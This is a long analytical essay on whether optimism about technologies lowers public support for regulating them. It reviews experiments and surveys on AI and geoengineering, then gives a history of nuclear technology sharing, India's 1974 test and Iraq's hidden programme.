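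Merk and colleagues think that people saw geoengineering as a threat and bought offsets to make its use less likely. About 42% of those who read about it said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But this explanation is incomplete, because people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, as did people with no objection to laboratory research on geoengineering.

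The result has limits. The researchers excluded almost half of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, mostly because they finished too quickly to have read the text carefully. Unlike the one-sided texts about nuclear power, the text also described the dangers of geoengineering, and a confident promise of a cheap remedy might have had a different effect. Merk and colleagues add that politicians and interest groups could still use geoengineering as a reason to do less. The experiment is nevertheless good evidence that people do not automatically drop a precaution when they hear of a remedy, and it is stronger evidence than an opinion survey because the participants gave up money.

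### Fear and a sense of efficacy

If confidence reduces precaution, fear should increase it. Fear appeals are messages that describe what will happen to people who do not take a recommended action, such as getting vaccinated. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, with a total of 27,372 people. On average, more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received the more frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, instead of 50%.

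Fear appeals had a greater effect when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can carry out the recommended action or that it will work. They also had a greater effect when they described the harm as severe and the audience as likely to suffer it, and when they recommended a one-time action instead of a repeated one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

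Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, still advised against relying on fear alone. She said teaching people the skills they need to change their behaviour would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She also pointed out that the studies compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. Other researchers doubt that fear appeals work outside rare cases, because frightened people may become defensive. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the dispute as continuing.

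The evidence is also weaker for behaviour than for attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a fear appeal.

Fear may also affect people's precautions without changing how likely they think the harm is. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment in which prominent warnings of a serious computer security threat caused more fear and stronger intentions to take protective measures than inconspicuous warnings of a mild one. But the groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerable they felt. This is a problem for any theory that says warnings lead people to protect themselves only by changing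 how much risk they perceive.

Fear appeals mostly recommend things that one person can do. Someone worried about a laboratory across town can't inspect it and can only vote, complain or sign a petition. If efficacy matters as much here as it does in health, frightening people about a technology will have more effect if they believe that a rule would work and that they can help bring it about.

A smaller danger can motivate people more than the largest imaginable one. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about threats to humanity's survival did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and don't connect human extinction with their own lives.

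### Evidence that people misuse AI

Experiments on benefits and fear do not show what happens when people learn how the holders of a technology behave. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) tested this with 1,985 Americans in June 2024. One group read about campaigns that use AI to deceive voters. Two other groups each read about a more ordinary use, either running a campaign's internal operations or reaching voters, and a control group read nothing.

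In the control group, 29% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. Those who had read about deception were also more supportive of strict oversight of AI in elections and of putting safety before innovation. Learning about bad use increased support for both oversight and restriction, as the general claim would predict. A halt to all development would go well beyond the problem of politicians faking videos, since it would also stop medical research with AI.

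In a further experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, Jungherr and colleagues attributed the deception to one party or the other. Respondents disapproved of the deception but did not significantly lower their opinion of the party responsible. Democrats became more willing to halt AI development whichever party was to blame. People may respond to misuse by losing confidence in the technology, even when they still support whoever misused it.

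The experiment provides less evidence about good use. Jungherr and colleagues mainly compared the other groups with the one that had read about deception. This shows that reading about deception increased demand for rules, but not whether reading about harmless uses would reduce it. The two effects could differ in size, because a person who already assumes that most campaigns behave decently learns little from another example.

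### What people assume about safeguards

People who hear nothing about safeguards may assume that somebody has put them in place. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, included a small experiment that bears on this in a survey of AI researchers and American adults. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Some then learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some learned that it had none, and a control group learned nothing about safeguards. They rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support):

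| Information about safeguards | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Safeguards exist | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| No safeguards exist | −0.60 | −0.70 |

The control group answered much as if safeguards were in place. Across both samples, its support did not differ significantly from that of people who knew about safeguards, and it was about 0.9 points higher than that of people who knew there were none. Support in the control and safeguards groups was almost identical among AI researchers and less similar among the public.

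This result would make sense if people presume that a company has taken precautions, because a missing safeguard may then cause little concern until someone points it out. But Dreksler and colleagues did not ask respondents what they had assumed. The statement that no safeguards existed may also have made people think about suffering for the first time, or sounded like an accusation of negligence. Respondents also rated a project rather than a proposed law, and the safeguards protected the AI from suffering rather than the public from misuse.

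### Optimistic messages about AI

Researchers have only recently begun to test whether good news about AI reduces support for regulating it, and some experiments with optimistic messages measured other outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, gave 10,800 people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, but reported how concerned they were, not which rules they wanted. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared descriptions of AI's benefits in public administration with descriptions that also mentioned its drawbacks. It measured people's sense of control, trust in government and willingness to let AI do the work.

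The closest test is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents read either a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

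Among respondents who were shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The balanced statement raised this share by 4.0 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, less than half the effect of the pessimistic one, and this reduction came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI beforehand.

The results for specific policies fit the general claim less well. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation compared with reading nothing. Perhaps reading about AI at all made rules seem more relevant. The optimistic statement also increased support for innovation tax credits, so some respondents may have wanted the government to both promote the technology and regulate it.

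The optimism in this experiment was also about benefits, since the politician predicted economic growth rather than responsible use of AI by companies and governments. The politician's promise to promote AI may have influenced respondents as much as the forecast did. To test the effect of confidence in good use, an experiment would have to describe the developers as trustworthy, leave the expected benefits unchanged and ask separately about inspections, bans and security spending, which none of these AI experiments did.

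The effects of a single short message also seem to fade quickly. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 people again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between those who had read different statements. Repeated advertising or news coverage might have a more lasting effect.

Battiston and colleagues also invited respondents to sign a real petition on Change.org. The optimistic statement reduced the share who said they would sign any petition by 3 percentage points, mostly by reducing support for the petition to protect workers. Overall, about 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% of the sample did. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether optimism had affected actual signing.

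## What surveys show about optimism and support for regulating AI

An optimistic message about AI had only a small, temporary effect on what people wanted politicians to do. Surveys measure the confidence people already have, which may have built up over years. They can show whether confident people want fewer rules than worried people do.

### Trust in AI and support for slowing it down

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated their trust in AI products such as chatbots, in the companies that make them, and in governments. They also rated the risks of AI, including whether it was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them personally.

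Both outcomes in the study were forms of restriction. One was slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The other was a ban on developing sentient or smarter-than-human AI, and on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI.

The researchers used regression, a statistical method that can estimate how support for slowing AI down differs between people who have the same age, income and politics but trust AI to different degrees. On seven-point scales, people with 1.6 points more trust in AI were about 0.6 points less supportive of slowing it down. That difference in support is 0.37 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and was about 1.6 points on both scales.

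The table shows how support changed with each additional standard deviation of trust or perceived risk. The columns marked "same perceived risk" compare people who also thought AI equally dangerous:

| One standard deviation more | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, same perceived risk | Banning advanced AI | Banning advanced AI, same perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI products | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
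| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (may be chance) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |

Among people who perceived the same risk, trust in AI made only about half as much difference to support for restriction. Trust may therefore reduce that support partly by making AI seem less dangerous. But the results would be the same if fear came first, since someone alarmed by AI might stop trusting chatbots and also want to slow development. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test cause and effect.

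Perceived risk had the strongest relationship with support for restriction, but the survey's design may have inflated it. People rated statements about AI's harms and about banning AI in the same sitting, so a general dislike of AI could have influenced all their answers.

The survey measured confidence in good use only indirectly. Its score for trust in companies included a question about motives (whether the makers of large language models put safety before profits) and another about competence (whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions). Because the researchers averaged the answers, we cannot tell which belief mattered more. Trust in AI products is an even less direct measure, since someone can rely on a chatbot's answers and still fear what a government would do with the same technology.

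The measure of trust in government partly captures a belief that regulation would work, because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the adjusted association with support for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it. Trust in government is associated with more support for restriction only after adjusting for trust in AI and its makers.

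### Support for regulation in seven countries

The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg found a different result for trust in companies. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

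People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjustment for country, age, education and other characteristics. However, people who chose the midpoint between risk and opportunity scored 0.21 points lower than the optimists, so support for regulation did not fall steadily as optimism rose. Perhaps the middle group included many people with no firm opinion, who chose the midpoint for regulation as well.

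Trust in technology firms had no clear relationship with support for regulation. In a second analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the odds of scoring at least 5, which meant agreeing at least somewhat, were about 30% higher for people with high trust than for people with low trust. This is the opposite of what the general claim predicts. Income mattered much more. People with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher than people with low incomes, about the same as the difference between people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity.

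Trust affected who people wanted to write the rules. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, which varied at random in their aim, who would develop them and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, and about 3 points more likely if governments rather than technology firms would develop it. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government, but still leaned slightly towards it.

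This fits the 2024 research in which people with more trust in technology corporations preferred more self-regulation. Someone who trusts companies may agree that AI needs rules but be happy to let the companies write them. Confidence could then weaken safeguards without reducing support for regulation, because a company has reasons to write rules that cost it little.

### Experts who are optimistic but want regulation

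If optimism about AI's benefits greatly reduced the demand for rules, AI experts would want far fewer rules than the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. They drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| View | AI experts | American public |
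|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% |

The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to have a positive effect, but almost as likely to worry about weak regulation. Similar shares of both groups were also highly concerned about specific problems, such as people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and biased decisions (55% of each group).

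Many experts who expected large benefits evidently did not trust the companies involved. Among experts working at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working at private companies. This question comes closer to measuring confidence that AI will be used well than anything Bullock and colleagues asked. The answers suggest that the experts' optimism was largely about what AI can do rather than how companies will behave.

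However, comparing averages can hide an effect within each group. The most optimistic experts may have wanted less regulation than their colleagues. Experts also know more about AI, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation. The experts' knowledge could have raised their support for regulation while their optimism lowered it.

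Answers to the question about regulation also depended on what people expected the government to do. Someone who wants only light rules may worry about too little regulation if they expect none. Most people in both groups doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively.

### Oversight and restriction

These results conflict less if people who trust AI companies accept oversight but resist restriction. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing and banning AI, and found that people with more trust supported these measures less. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, and found no such relationship. Someone who wants only annual safety tests could agree with that statement as strongly as someone who wants a ban.

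Answers to Lundgren and Tallberg's broader statement varied about as much as answers about slowing AI did in the American survey, so the difference is not simply that almost everyone agreed with the statement, leaving little variation for trust to explain. But the two surveys took place more than two years apart, in different sets of countries, and used different questions about trust, any of which could be responsible. A proper test would be to ask the same people about both mandatory safety testing and a pause in development, then check whether trust reduces support for the pause more than for the testing.

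Restriction is sometimes more popular than oversight. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of 1,001 American voters surveyed in July 2023 preferred to slow AI development, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it. Voters who dislike federal agencies can still favor a slowdown, especially when no enforcer is specified. In the same poll, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

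The organisation behind that poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, favours a cautious approach to AI. A survey of 21 countries for Google, reported by Ipsos (2026), suggested that the public sees AI more favourably. Respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Both results could be accurate, since a person may want to slow AI down because it seems dangerous and still see no reason to protect an old industry from competition.

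More recent polling suggests that Americans agree more about keeping AI under human control than about whether it is developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought it was too fast. Yet about 80% of adults, including most people in both parties, considered it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation. People who share the goal of human control may still disagree about whether it requires inspections or a halt.

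None of these questions were about spending on security, which people may want even from companies they trust. Company managers decide how much to spend, and their confidence may differ from the public's.

### Changing views among American officials

Local officials can turn demand for regulation into law more directly than the general public can. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

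| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats only) | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans only) | 43% | 68% |

Optimism fell as support for regulation rose, which is consistent with the general claim. But ChatGPT also drew much attention to AI, which could have increased support for regulation even among officials whose expectations had not changed. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences during that year.

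Perceived risk only partly explains officials' support for regulating AI. Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation in both years.

These officials' support for regulation may also have had little immediate effect on policy. In the surveys, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel informed enough to make them.

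Americans are using AI more but have not become more confident in it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more adults were using chatbots than in 2024, but that more adults expected AI to affect society negatively than positively. In the same February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from the following month, also found that use was rising while opinions worsened.

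In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who used or heard about AI more often were slightly less supportive of slowing it down. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared people with the same levels of trust. Using AI may therefore reduce support for a slowdown only if it also makes people trust the technology.

### Optimism and regulation in China

Optimism about AI has often grown outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos polls from 30 countries. In many of these countries, the share of people who said AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks was higher in 2025 than in 2022. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people only once, so their results cannot show whether support for regulation fell as optimism rose. But at the end of 2025, average support for regulation was above neutral in all seven countries they surveyed.

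Chinese respondents had the highest average support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, at 5.59 out of 7, even though people in China tend to be among the most optimistic about AI in international surveys. If optimism generally reduces support for regulation, we would expect them to want less of it than others.

One possible reason is that they expected regulation to help AI succeed, with the state directing a technology they welcomed rather than holding it back. They preferred governments over technology firms to develop the rules, more strongly than people in any other country surveyed. But their preference for safety over innovation was weak and could have been due to chance.

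They may also have had more faith in the regulator. A 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG asked people in 17 countries about their confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The table sets the results that Axios reported beside Lundgren and Tallberg's averages for the same countries:

| Country | Confident in government's ability to regulate AI (2023) | Average support for regulating AI, from 1 to 7 (2025) |
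|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 5.59 |
| India | 70% | 4.77 |
| United States | 49% | 5.40 |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 5.54 |

India does not fit this explanation. Indians had the second-highest confidence in government of these four countries but the lowest support for regulation. The British had the least confidence but supported regulation almost as much as the Chinese did. In a Fox News poll, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of US voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, although 60% thought the use of AI was spreading too fast. People can evidently want control over a technology while doubting the officials in charge, much as voters in Aghion and colleagues' model may prefer corrupt regulation to none.

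China's lead may also partly reflect differences between the samples. Only 11% of the Chinese sample had low incomes by national standards, compared with 54% of the British sample, and people with higher incomes were generally more supportive of regulation. After Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for income, education, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, average support was about 0.3 points lower in China than in Britain, but Chinese respondents were still somewhat more likely to give a score of at least 5. Both can be true because Chinese answers varied less than those in any other country, so a large majority could agree without many agreeing strongly.

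People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher, which Lundgren and Tallberg think probably reflects how they answer surveys rather than a real difference in preferences. Some may also have hesitated to disagree with government policy. The Chinese results are good evidence that an optimistic public can support regulation, but weak evidence that it wants more regulation than a worried public does.

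### When regulation creates confidence

Regulation may also make people optimistic. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect is really the cause. For example, many people will swallow a tablet from a company they have never heard of because they assume that a regulator has checked it. Their trust in the company results from regulation, so it doesn't show that they would be happy without any.

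Suppose one country requires every AI model to be tested before release, and this rule makes people there trust AI companies more. Another country requires no testing. In the first country, 80% of people trust AI companies and 30% want new rules. In the second, 40% trust the companies and 70% want new rules. A survey of both countries would find that trust goes with less demand for new rules, but this would not mean that trust had made people complacent.

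Reverse causation could help explain the Chinese results if people are optimistic about AI because they expect the state to control it. It is less likely to explain the relationship that Bullock and colleagues found in 2023, because the United States then had no comprehensive federal law on AI that could have led Americans to trust AI companies. Some may still have trusted the companies because they relied on product safety laws or assumed that the government would step in if anything went wrong.

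Researchers could separate the two directions of causation by surveying the same people before and after a law took effect. If trust rose only afterwards, and did not rise among similar people elsewhere, the law would be a likely cause. Aghion and colleagues tried a similar comparison using the end of communism, though not for trust in a technology.

It would also help to ask whether the government should repeal a rule already in force. Most surveys ask whether people want more regulation, and someone who is satisfied with strict existing rules may answer no, just like someone who wants no rules at all. The repeal question would distinguish them. People whose confidence depends on the rule should want to keep it, while people who trust the companies regardless should be more willing to repeal it.

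## Sharing nuclear technology abroad after 1953

In 1953 the US government had to decide how freely to share nuclear technology with other countries. Experts had already told it that those countries' promises would give little protection.

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, how the world could control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is often called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after two of the officials involved. The consultants proposed removing the most dangerous work from national control. They started from the fact that making electricity and making bombs require much of the same work. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can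 also enrich it for weapons. If countries ran their own nuclear industries and merely promised not to make bombs, everyone else would have to rely on their good faith. Even honest governments would then suspect their rivals of cheating, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

Most people who had thought about the problem wanted to add international inspectors. The consultants had begun with the same idea, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Talented scientists would not want a career in policing, and companies would resent foreigners learning their secrets. Barnard and the other consultants still considered inspection vital, but thought it would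 work only if there were much less to inspect. They therefore wanted an international authority to run the dangerous activities and leave the safer ones to individual countries.

The United States took a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations later in 1946. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the plan failed partly because the Soviet Union would not agree to strict monitoring and sanctions. American governments relied on secrecy instead, but by the end of 1952 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons.

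### What Atoms for Peace offered

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Eisenhower said one advantage of his proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, was that work could begin without the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would arouse. The consultants had wanted international control before countries built up their nuclear industries, but under Atoms for Peace the industries came first.

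The international store of material never became important. Instead, the United States signed agreements with individual countries and supplied them with research reactors, fuel and training. Israel and Pakistan received their first reactors this way. The United States eventually exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries, mostly for research reactors. The Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons under a similar programme.

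Governments also shared technical knowledge. In August 1955, scientists from many countries met in Geneva for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where they presented work that governments had until recently kept secret. The proceedings filled 17 volumes and covered reactor design, the geology of uranium and the chemical processing of used fuel, which is how a country obtains plutonium from a reactor. One volume dealt with law, administration, health and safety. The conference met three more times, and the word "safeguards" first appeared in the title of a volume in 1971. These were scientific meetings, so the titles are weak evidence of what governments thought about control. Publishing this knowledge was harder to reverse than other kinds of help, such as supplying fuel, which a supplier could stop.

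In the 1950s, the strictness of the checks that came with this help depended mostly on what each supplier demanded. From 1954, American law required any government receiving nuclear material to guarantee not to use it for military purposes, and many agreements also gave American officials the right to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's speech, opened in 1957. Brown's *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* describes its safeguards as ways of verifying that countries are not misusing civil facilities or diverting material from them. But the agency did not adopt its first safeguards rules until 1961, and for years they covered only the facilities that governments had agreed to submit.

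### What American officials expected

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes internal papers showing that American officials were concerned about weapons and did not simply trust other countries to use the technology peacefully. In December 1957, the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology "will enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards" against the diversion of material to weapons. By April 1960, official US policy was to discourage Sweden, a friendly democracy, from building a bomb. The United States also kept enriched uranium cheap to encourage countries to choose reactors that were less suited to making weapons material and that depended on American fuel.

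These officials were confident mainly in their own influence. They expected customers to accept controls in order to keep receiving supplies. Their confidence was closer to a belief that safeguards would hold than to a belief that the holders of a technology would behave well. On 23 May 1974, five days after India tested a nuclear explosive, a government study group still argued that a vigorous programme of nuclear trade would help the United States maintain influence over foreign programmes.

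The Cold War gave officials another reason to share. Eisenhower's speech was part of a publicity campaign to balance public fear of nuclear war with hope for peaceful uses, while the American arsenal grew during his presidency from about 1,000 weapons to about 20,000. Supplying reactors was also a way to win allies. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, by the United States and other suppliers, to find out why countries offered this help. The agreements fitted strategic motives, such as strengthening allies and the enemies of enemies. Fuhrmann found very little support for the alternative explanation, that suppliers were guided by norms and by concern about the spread of weapons. Suppliers may have trusted their allies, but they do not seem to have chosen countries mainly for their record on weapons.

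### India's reactor and the 1974 test

In 1956, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. The reactor, which became known as CIRUS after Canada, India and the United States, began operating in 1960. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect the reactor, and the IAEA did not yet exist. Barnard and colleagues had warned about this arrangement, in which the only protection was a government's word.

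Canada had some reason to trust India. The two countries were partners in the Commonwealth, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was a prominent campaigner for nuclear disarmament. But trust only partly explains why Canada did not insist on inspection. Indian negotiators strongly opposed it because they saw it as a way for the powerful countries to keep control of the technology. If Canada had insisted, India might have rejected the agreement and turned to another supplier.

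India then built a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. According to Miller, India justified such facilities as part of a civil energy programme, as did Pakistan and South Africa. In 1970, the United States told India that using plutonium from CIRUS in any explosion would break the agreement, even if India called the explosion peaceful. In 1971, the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that a test would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation. Both suppliers saw the danger by then, but they had no inspectors at the reactor and no agreed right to remove the plutonium.

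On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. Fuhrmann, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the plutonium came from the Canadian-supplied reactor. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. The claim had some plausibility because the United States had also spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas, and nobody had written down in 1956 whether "peaceful" covered explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbade members without nuclear weapons to build any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes, but India had refused to join.

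Suppliers tightened their terms after India's 1974 nuclear test. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and in the mid-1970s it threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless South Korea gave up plans for a plant to separate plutonium. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which called for IAEA safeguards on exports and a commitment to peaceful use. In 1978, the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the customer had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the same condition until 1992.

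### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had accepted the inspections that CIRUS lacked. IAEA inspectors visited the facilities Iraq declared and checked that no nuclear material was missing. France had supplied a research reactor, Osirak, which Iraq probably intended to use for weapons. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret.

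The inspectors checked only the sites that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could request special inspections elsewhere, but it had not used this power to search for secret sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered Iraq's secret programme. Miller estimates that Iraq had probably been only a few years from a basic nuclear weapon.

American intelligence had also missed Iraq's weapons program. In 1983, the Central Intelligence Agency found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and judged that Iraq could not have a weapons capability by the 1990s without a large reactor from abroad. The analysts did not assume that Iraq's intentions were peaceful, but they expected it to use a reactor and paid too little attention to uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb.

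The limits on the inspectors came instead from governments that had no intention of building a bomb but resisted intrusive inspection of their own plants. When governments negotiated the treaty's inspection rules around 1970, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan wanted to protect their commercial secrets and keep inspections brief, an objection Barnard and colleagues had foreseen in 1946. The weak rules these countries obtained also applied to Iraq.

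In 1997, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards. A country that adopts it must give the agency more information about its nuclear activities, let inspectors visit more places at short notice and allow them to take environmental samples. The aim is to check that the country has declared everything, as well as that the declared material is still in place. In *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program*, Stern and Pepper (2013) write that a sound safeguards system has two tasks, one of which is to provide assurance that a country has no undeclared activities. The protocol is voluntary, so a government hiding nuclear activities can decline it, though refusing may attract suspicion.

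### The statistical dispute over civil assistance

Civil nuclear help went wrong in India and Iraq, but many other countries received reactors without ever seeking a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used the data on more than 2,000 agreements to compare countries that had received different amounts of help. Those that had received more were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors increased the likelihood. Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, extended the analysis to nuclear trade between 1945 and 2000 and found that the danger was greatest when a country received help and then went through an international crisis.

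Fuhrmann argues that civil nuclear assistance makes a weapons programme cheaper, so a government that feels threatened is more willing to start one. Causation might also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil nuclear agreements.

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. The data covered 1954 to 2000 and counted each country once for every year it appeared. The table gives Miller's rates, along with the number of new weapons programmes they imply:

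| Country's situation in a given year | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The answer depends on whether reactors under construction count. If they do, countries with energy programmes started weapons programmes at more than twice the rate of others. At the higher rate, 0.51% a year, a country would have about a 14% chance of starting one over 30 years, compared with 6% at the lower rate. But the higher rate is based on only four cases, and the difference could be due to chance. One of the four, Iran, had stopped work on its power reactor when it began seeking weapons.

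Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes it easier to build a bomb. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, using three measures of energy programmes and different sets of adjustments. None showed a clear effect, and in seven, energy programmes went with slightly less pursuit of weapons. On the broadest measure, after adjustment for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. A large effect looks unlikely.

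Energy programmes also made little difference to whether countries that sought weapons obtained them. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. This comparison is sensitive to how North Korea is classified. Miller counts it among the countries without an energy programme because it never had a working one. Moving it to the other group would change the success rates to 50% for countries with programmes and about 29% for those without.

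Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than 20 countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller counted India as a country with an energy programme, but he left out research reactors, including CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's test. Together, the two studies suggest that training and research help may be riskier than power stations, even though power stations are far larger.

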